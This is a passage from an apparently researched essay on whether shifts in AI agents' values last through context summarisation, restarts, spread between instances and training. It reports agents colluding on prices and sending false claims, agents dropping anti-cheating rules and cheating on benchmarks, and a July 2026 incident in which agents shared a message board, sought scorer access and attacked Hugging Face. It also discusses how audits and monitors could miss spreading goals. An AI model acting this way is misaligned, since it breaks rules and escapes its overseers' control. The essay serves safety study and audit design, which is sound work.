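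The odds that an email was misaligned fell by about 10.5% every 30 simulated days (odds ratio 0.895, 95% confidence interval 0.836 to 0.959), although the researchers had expected misaligned emails to become more common as the year went on. Over a full year, the odds would fall by about 74%, so an agent that began with 20% of its emails misaligned would end at about 6%. The confidence interval allows for a fall in the odds of anywhere from 40% to nearly 90% over the year.

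The worst agents might have gone bankrupt and stopped writing, which would make the survivors look better. But the odds fell at almost the same rate within individual agents, so bankruptcy can't be the whole explanation. The agents may also have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine, or had less use for schemes as the end of the year approached. Because the data are observational, Li and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

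In a more recent contest that started similarly, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began to coordinate prices after learning that their machines would compete on the same street, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). They did not need a long history to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

The decline is weaker evidence about values than the word "misaligned" suggests. About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false claims, often about payments or deliveries the agent said it had made. Summaries of the agents' reasoning were available for 218 of the flagged emails and confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33, mostly about collusion. The summaries could have left out some intentions, but many of the false claims may have been careless mistakes. If so, part of the decline would mean that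 the agents made fewer errors, not that they became more honest.

The emails also give some support to the idea that bad conduct sustains itself. An agent was more likely to send a misaligned email if it had recently sent one to the same rival (odds ratio 1.64) or received one from that rival (1.63). These two effects alone could have produced a spiral of dishonest messages, but the misaligned share of emails fell over the year, so something outweighed them.

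## What remains after the context is summarised, cleared, copied or trained on

Premise 5 is that a change in values outlasts its cause. Suppose the hospital fundraiser concludes, a few thousand steps into its run, that raising more money is always sound policy, and writes this down. Later, the harness may summarise the context containing this note, an operator may clear that context, other instances may read the note, or a developer may train a model on the record of the run.

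### What a summary keeps

A harness usually compacts the context when it fills 90% to 95% of the window. The harness prompts the model to summarise its progress, puts the summary in a fresh context with the system prompt and an instruction to continue, and discards the rest. A goal in the system prompt is therefore kept word for word. The fundraiser's conclusion, like anything a user said or a tool returned, lasts only if the summary includes it.

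The survey of long tasks by Chen and colleagues warns that compaction can silently erase safety constraints. It cites *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), which tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The agent then did unrelated work until the harness compacted the history, and then someone asked it to do what the rule forbade. While the rule was still in context, no model broke it. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes. Models that had never seen a rule carried out the request 47% of the time, so compaction undid almost two thirds of the rule's effect.

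Compaction endangers assigned goals and instructions far more than trained dispositions. It raised violations of company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms by only 6. Two of the four safety norms, against disclosing a customer's social security number and against disabling audit logs, didn't weaken at all. Training had already taught the models to refuse most requests that violated the safety norms, so losing the written rule made little difference.

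Where the rule appeared also mattered. In a smaller test with three models, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, but violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from a user, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules 7% of the time with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen used tight word limits, which made the losses worse. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule, compared with 23% with a 15-word limit.

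A long run goes through many compactions, and each new summary starts from the last one. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports results from *ProgramBench*, a test in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the harness's instructions explicitly called for including constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

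Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed agents with stored memories over 50 to 200 sessions, in more than 400 runs. They describe each new memory as

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

where M(t) is the memory before session t, H(t) is the record of that session and U is the procedure that rewrites the memory. Anything missing from both M(t) and H(t) is gone for good. Some agents lost details as they rewrote their memories, and some kept using a value that the user had since changed. Replacing the model that maintained a memory also made it lose facts it had previously kept, although this hardly affected systems that retrieved stored records. These are findings about facts, but they suggest that an agent could lose a conclusion because its operator upgraded the model, or go on acting on one that it had already abandoned.

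### Whether a value would outlast a rule

A rule about what to leave alone is easy to lose because obeying it leaves no trace. For example, an agent that never touches a folder produces no file that explains why. A preference for money would show in every budget and appeal the fundraiser wrote, so the agent could infer it from those files after the original sentence was gone. This explanation fits the coding sessions described earlier, where summaries lost instructions about what to avoid much more often than instructions about what to build, which an agent can usually recover from its own work.

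A value may also be more likely to survive if the agent repeats it. Wang and colleagues examined transcripts of coding agents working under real constraints from software projects, and found that some agents restated a constraint as they worked. Keeping only the last five turns of these transcripts preserved 17.5% of the constraints, compared with at most 0.4% of constraints that the researchers had planted at the start of other transcripts. Most of the summarising models also retained a constraint better when it appeared near the end of the transcript. An agent that mentioned a value with every decision would keep it near the end.

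A simple calculation shows how much restatement could matter. Let x be the share of runs in which the conclusion is in the context just before a summary, and q the chance that the summary keeps it. Let r be the chance that an agent without the conclusion writes it again before the next summary. Then

next x = qx + r(1 − qx)

If each summary has an 80% chance of keeping the conclusion (q = 0.8) and the agent never writes it again, it survives ten summaries in only 11% of runs. If the agent also has a 20% chance of restating it after each summary (r = 0.2), the share of runs that still have it levels off at 56%. With a 50% chance (r = 0.5), the share levels off at 83%. These probabilities are illustrative, but even a modest chance of restatement keeps the share from falling towards zero.

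The measurements give less reason to expect a value to survive. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 turns. Their closest category to a value, a preference among acceptable answers, was among the best preserved, but even the most successful summariser kept only 36% of these preferences.

The agent's state when it writes the summary might matter more. In the *ProgramBench* runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why it started. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* suggests that the cheating may instead lead the agent to leave the rules out of its summary, because an agent that is breaking a rule has little reason to restate it. If so, an agent whose priorities had shifted would tend to write summaries that favoured the new priorities. That would also help explain why the shift in manner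 that Ding and colleagues measured survived 169 compactions.

All of these compaction experiments tracked whether agents retained rules or facts. To test a value, researchers could persuade one agent that future patients matter as much as present ones and give another agent a rule with the same practical effect. After several compactions, they could compare how the two agents allocated a clinic's budget. If the persuaded agent still gave future patients equal weight after its summaries had stopped mentioning them, the researchers would need to check whether it was inferring the preference from its files or reaching the same conclusion again. If it was reaching the conclusion again, the lasting influence would be a tendency in the model's weights to do so during this kind of work.

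### Starting again

Clearing the context necessarily restores the trained disposition. In the trading simulation, drift rose when the temporary goal lasted longer, and clearing the context removed that increase. But restarting an agent rarely clears everything. The fundraiser's replacement would find a donor list, half-finished appeals and a plan for next year's campaign. Continuing to raise money would be the obvious next step, even for an instance with no particular attachment to fundraising. A stored memory file could also bring back the original sentence.

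An operator could delete the files along with the reasoning, but that would discard everything the run achieved. Deleting only the reasoning loses less, though some models depend on it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, agents tried to reproduce published AI research while the harness discarded their earlier reasoning before each summary. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as before. Frequent compaction also lowered the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 0.38 when the harness summarised at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it waited until at least 260,000. GPT-5.4's scores, however, didn't fall even after 16 or more compactions.

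Those tasks suit restarts unusually well, because the objective never changes and the agent's progress is saved in its files. But an agent that has spent two days ruling out causes of a fault may have produced little except knowledge of what didn't work, and clearing that knowledge would make it repeat the work.

Restarts also help less if a shift develops early in a run. Most of the conversational changes in earlier sections levelled off within about ten turns. If agent runs behave similarly, clearing the context every few hours would remove a shift, but it would return within minutes. Restarts are more useful against changes that keep accumulating, such as those under persistent one-sided pressure.

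### Goals that give an agent a reason to spread them

Clearing one instance's context doesn't affect other instances that have already read its conclusions. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2025, argues that some conclusions might be especially likely to reach them. An agent has no reason to pass on most of its conclusions, but it does have a reason to pass on a long-term goal, because it will achieve more of that goal if later instances share it.

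The essay describes a hypothetical model that dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does something small about this and moves on. Occasionally it leaves a note in a shared memory to make future instances care more, and some of those instances leave notes of their own. The attitude could become common even if it was rare at first and no single instance held it for long.

In a simple model from epidemiology, each instance with the goal passes it to R others on average. If R is below 1, one instance leads to a total of about 1/(1 − R), including the first, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the goal can keep spreading until no new instances are left to reach or someone intervenes. Redwood's argument in effect gives a reason to expect R to be higher for long-term goals than for other conclusions.

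Tests before release could easily miss the first case. If one run in 100,000 produces such a goal, an audit of 2,000 runs has about a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million runs should produce about ten. In 2026, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* called this the most plausible near-term route to a model that consistently works against its developer. A model that acquires such a goal during deployment has nothing to hide in earlier tests, whereas one that acquired it in training would have to hide it through most of them.

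The possible channels include shared code, the internet and, if agents get better at hacking, the system prompts and servers that other instances use. The closest precedent Redwood gives is a period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X, a strange trait that spread during deployment. But according to the 2025 essay, there were no clear examples of the full process, and nobody knew what medium it would use. The 2026 essay still describes the process as quite unlikely with current models, because they are too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning.

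The argument explains why an agent would send a goal better than it explains why another would adopt it. Each receiving agent already has dispositions from training. In UK AISI's tests, models that inherited a record of sabotage actively continued it in at most 7% of cases. If receiving agents have no inclination towards a goal, R could stay low however hard the sender tries.

### The shared message board of July 2026

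An incident at OpenAI gives unusually detailed evidence of spread between instances. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program by using a specified flaw. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents looking for another way to pass discovered they could leave messages for one another in the system that supplied their software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR and Redwood Research, traces what happened next. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

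About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. Participation had been about 20% before one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI analysis found that 97 sought access to the scoring program or information about it, and 89 looked for solutions or other agents' attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping peers or the group. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these labels in detail.

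Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such concerns seldom changed what the agents did, but one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering.

Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the others. This is the best evidence that a new value may have spread through shared text, with agents coming to care about the group more than about their instructions. However, many of these agents believed that the scoring program would already disqualify them for having seen an answer. One such agent gave up a large remaining budget after reasoning that its chances might already be close to zero. Another proposed a risky experiment that others then tried,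 but cancelled its own version shortly before submitting because the risk to its score was too high. At least some of the agents that helped their peers therefore still weighed that help against the goal in their prompts.

The timing also suggests that the dispositions existed before the board. On 6 July, OpenAI moved to a new copy of the software system, which erased the messages on an earlier board. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of 8 July new agents had built two more boards. The agent that started the main one didn't know about the others. OpenAI researchers also told the investigators that these models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The behaviour could start without a long context or inherited messages, so its most likely source is the weights.

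The 90% figure also comes from a selected group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small share of them were on the board. Many of those on the board had impossible tasks and were already trying to cheat. The board gave them a working method and credentials, and showed them that other agents were using both. That can change what an agent believes it can achieve without changing what it values. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases.

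Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators don't know why, but they think an outside process probably shut them down. The attack had also failed to produce the information about scoring that the agents were looking for. By 13 July, when Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, some had gone back to attacking OpenAI's software system. The attack on Hugging Face looks more like a tactic that stopped working than a lasting commitment.

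Some notes and practices outlasted the agents that created them. An agent with an impossible task passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, and the newer agent went on to direct hundreds of others. Agents that found the board after 13 July copied their predecessors' method of signing messages. But at least two agents appear to have invented personal mailboxes independently, so similar behaviour doesn't always mean that one agent copied another.

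A direct test for changed values would be to remove the board's messages from the context of an agent that had joined the attack, then give that agent an unrelated choice between following instructions and helping another agent. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on the main model, and OpenAI says it has deactivated the model and restricted researchers' access to it. On the available evidence, the agents' existing dispositions in a new situation explain the incident better than a change in values does.

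### From transcripts into weights

Of these events, only training on the record of a run changes θ, so only training can make a passing change appear in a fresh context with none of the original text. Developers already train models on model-written text. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says that almost all current models probably train on synthetic data, meaning data that models produced. In one common method, a developer has a model attempt problems with checkable answers, keeps the reasoning from successful attempts and adds it to the training data for later models.

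Training only on successful runs could amplify a habit that began in context. Suppose that in 1% of runs an agent comes to favour improper shortcuts, and that these raise its chance of a passing score from 20% to 60%. If a developer keeps only the passing runs, about 3% of them will contain shortcuts. If each new model took shortcuts as often as they appeared in its training data, the odds would triple every generation, and after five generations about 71% of runs would contain them. This is a worst case, because developers can filter the data, add examples of better behaviour or improve the scoring.

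Filtering may miss some of the effect. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that trained a model on synthetic records of agents that sometimes acted harmfully. The model became more misaligned, even when all the harmful actions were removed from the records first. Forethought reports a similar result for favourable attitudes towards a chosen target, which passed from one model to another even when the model filtering the data knew what to look for. So deleting the fundraiser's sentence about money might not be enough if its preference also showed in thousands of ordinary decisions.

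Forethought expects that developers can correct a specific, easily noticed behaviour by training against it. Broad attitudes may be harder to change between generations. One unusual run among millions would probably have little effect unless selection favoured it or many other runs had changed in the same way.

Online training would shorten this route by updating a model every few days on recent conversations, code and events while people were still using it. Redwood's 2026 essay treats this as a speculative channel for current systems. Online training also wouldn't necessarily pass on what an instance had concluded. In the 2025 essay's example, people rate the model's answers and the developer reinforces the good ones, so an instance would have to influence those ratings to pass on a goal. It could pass on a goal much more easily if the model were trained directly on the text of its work.

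Some research systems update only part of the model. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes SEAM, which keeps the main model fixed but stores experience in a small added module and improves that module with records of successful runs. Clearing the context would leave the changes to the module in place.

Experimental architectures adjust some of their weights as they read, using the same kind of update as ordinary training. If the system discards these changes at the end of a session, they last no longer than a context does. If it saves them, the next session starts from different weights, so a fresh context no longer restores the original disposition. Saving the changes would make premise 5 true in its strongest sense, but this route to lasting value change in deployed models is still speculative.

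### Checking a run that is still going

Repeating the pre-release tests in a fresh context would show whether later training had changed the model. It would not show whether an agent's choices had changed three thousand steps into its work, because the tests leave out the text that might have changed them.

A late audit would keep that text. A tester could question a disposable copy of the instance, as in the experiments on relational stance, but about decisions unrelated to its task, and compare the answers with a fresh instance's. If the fundraiser's copy recommended that a clinic raise its fees and a fresh instance didn't, the tester could remove parts of the context to find which ones sustained the difference. A second audit after the next compaction would show whether the shift survived.

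An agent asked about clinic fees may notice that the question is unrelated to its work, suspect a test and answer more carefully. Testing it with decisions that resemble the next step of its job would be less conspicuous but would give weaker evidence of a general change in values. Audits before release can't easily replace later ones because, as Redwood Research points out, a developer could build an artificial memory as large as a real one but might not be able to reproduce the long chain of events that determined what stayed in it.

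Redwood suggests repeating audits throughout a deployment, although they are expensive and the auditing team may already be working on the next model. It also suggests that a copy of the model with no access to the shared memory could monitor the others. The monitor wouldn't have read whatever had changed them, but it might also lack the context to recognise a harmful action. A developer could instead ask the working model whether its memory contained signs of a spreading goal, but this would work only until the model adopted the goal.

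In its 2026 review of companies' risk reports, Redwood Research found that only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed misalignment spreading during deployment. A key part of Anthropic's case was that the model wasn't good enough at making long-term plans and secretly carrying them out. Redwood largely agreed but expected this argument to stop holding as models improved, and recommended that Anthropic also assess whether a model's motivations stay stable after release.

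Audit timing should depend on what is known about drift. If most shifts appear early and then level off, an audit after fifty steps would catch many of the changes that an audit after five thousand would, with a much shorter run. Later audits would be most useful after a compaction, after an agent takes over another's work, or after the same outside pressure has lasted a long time.
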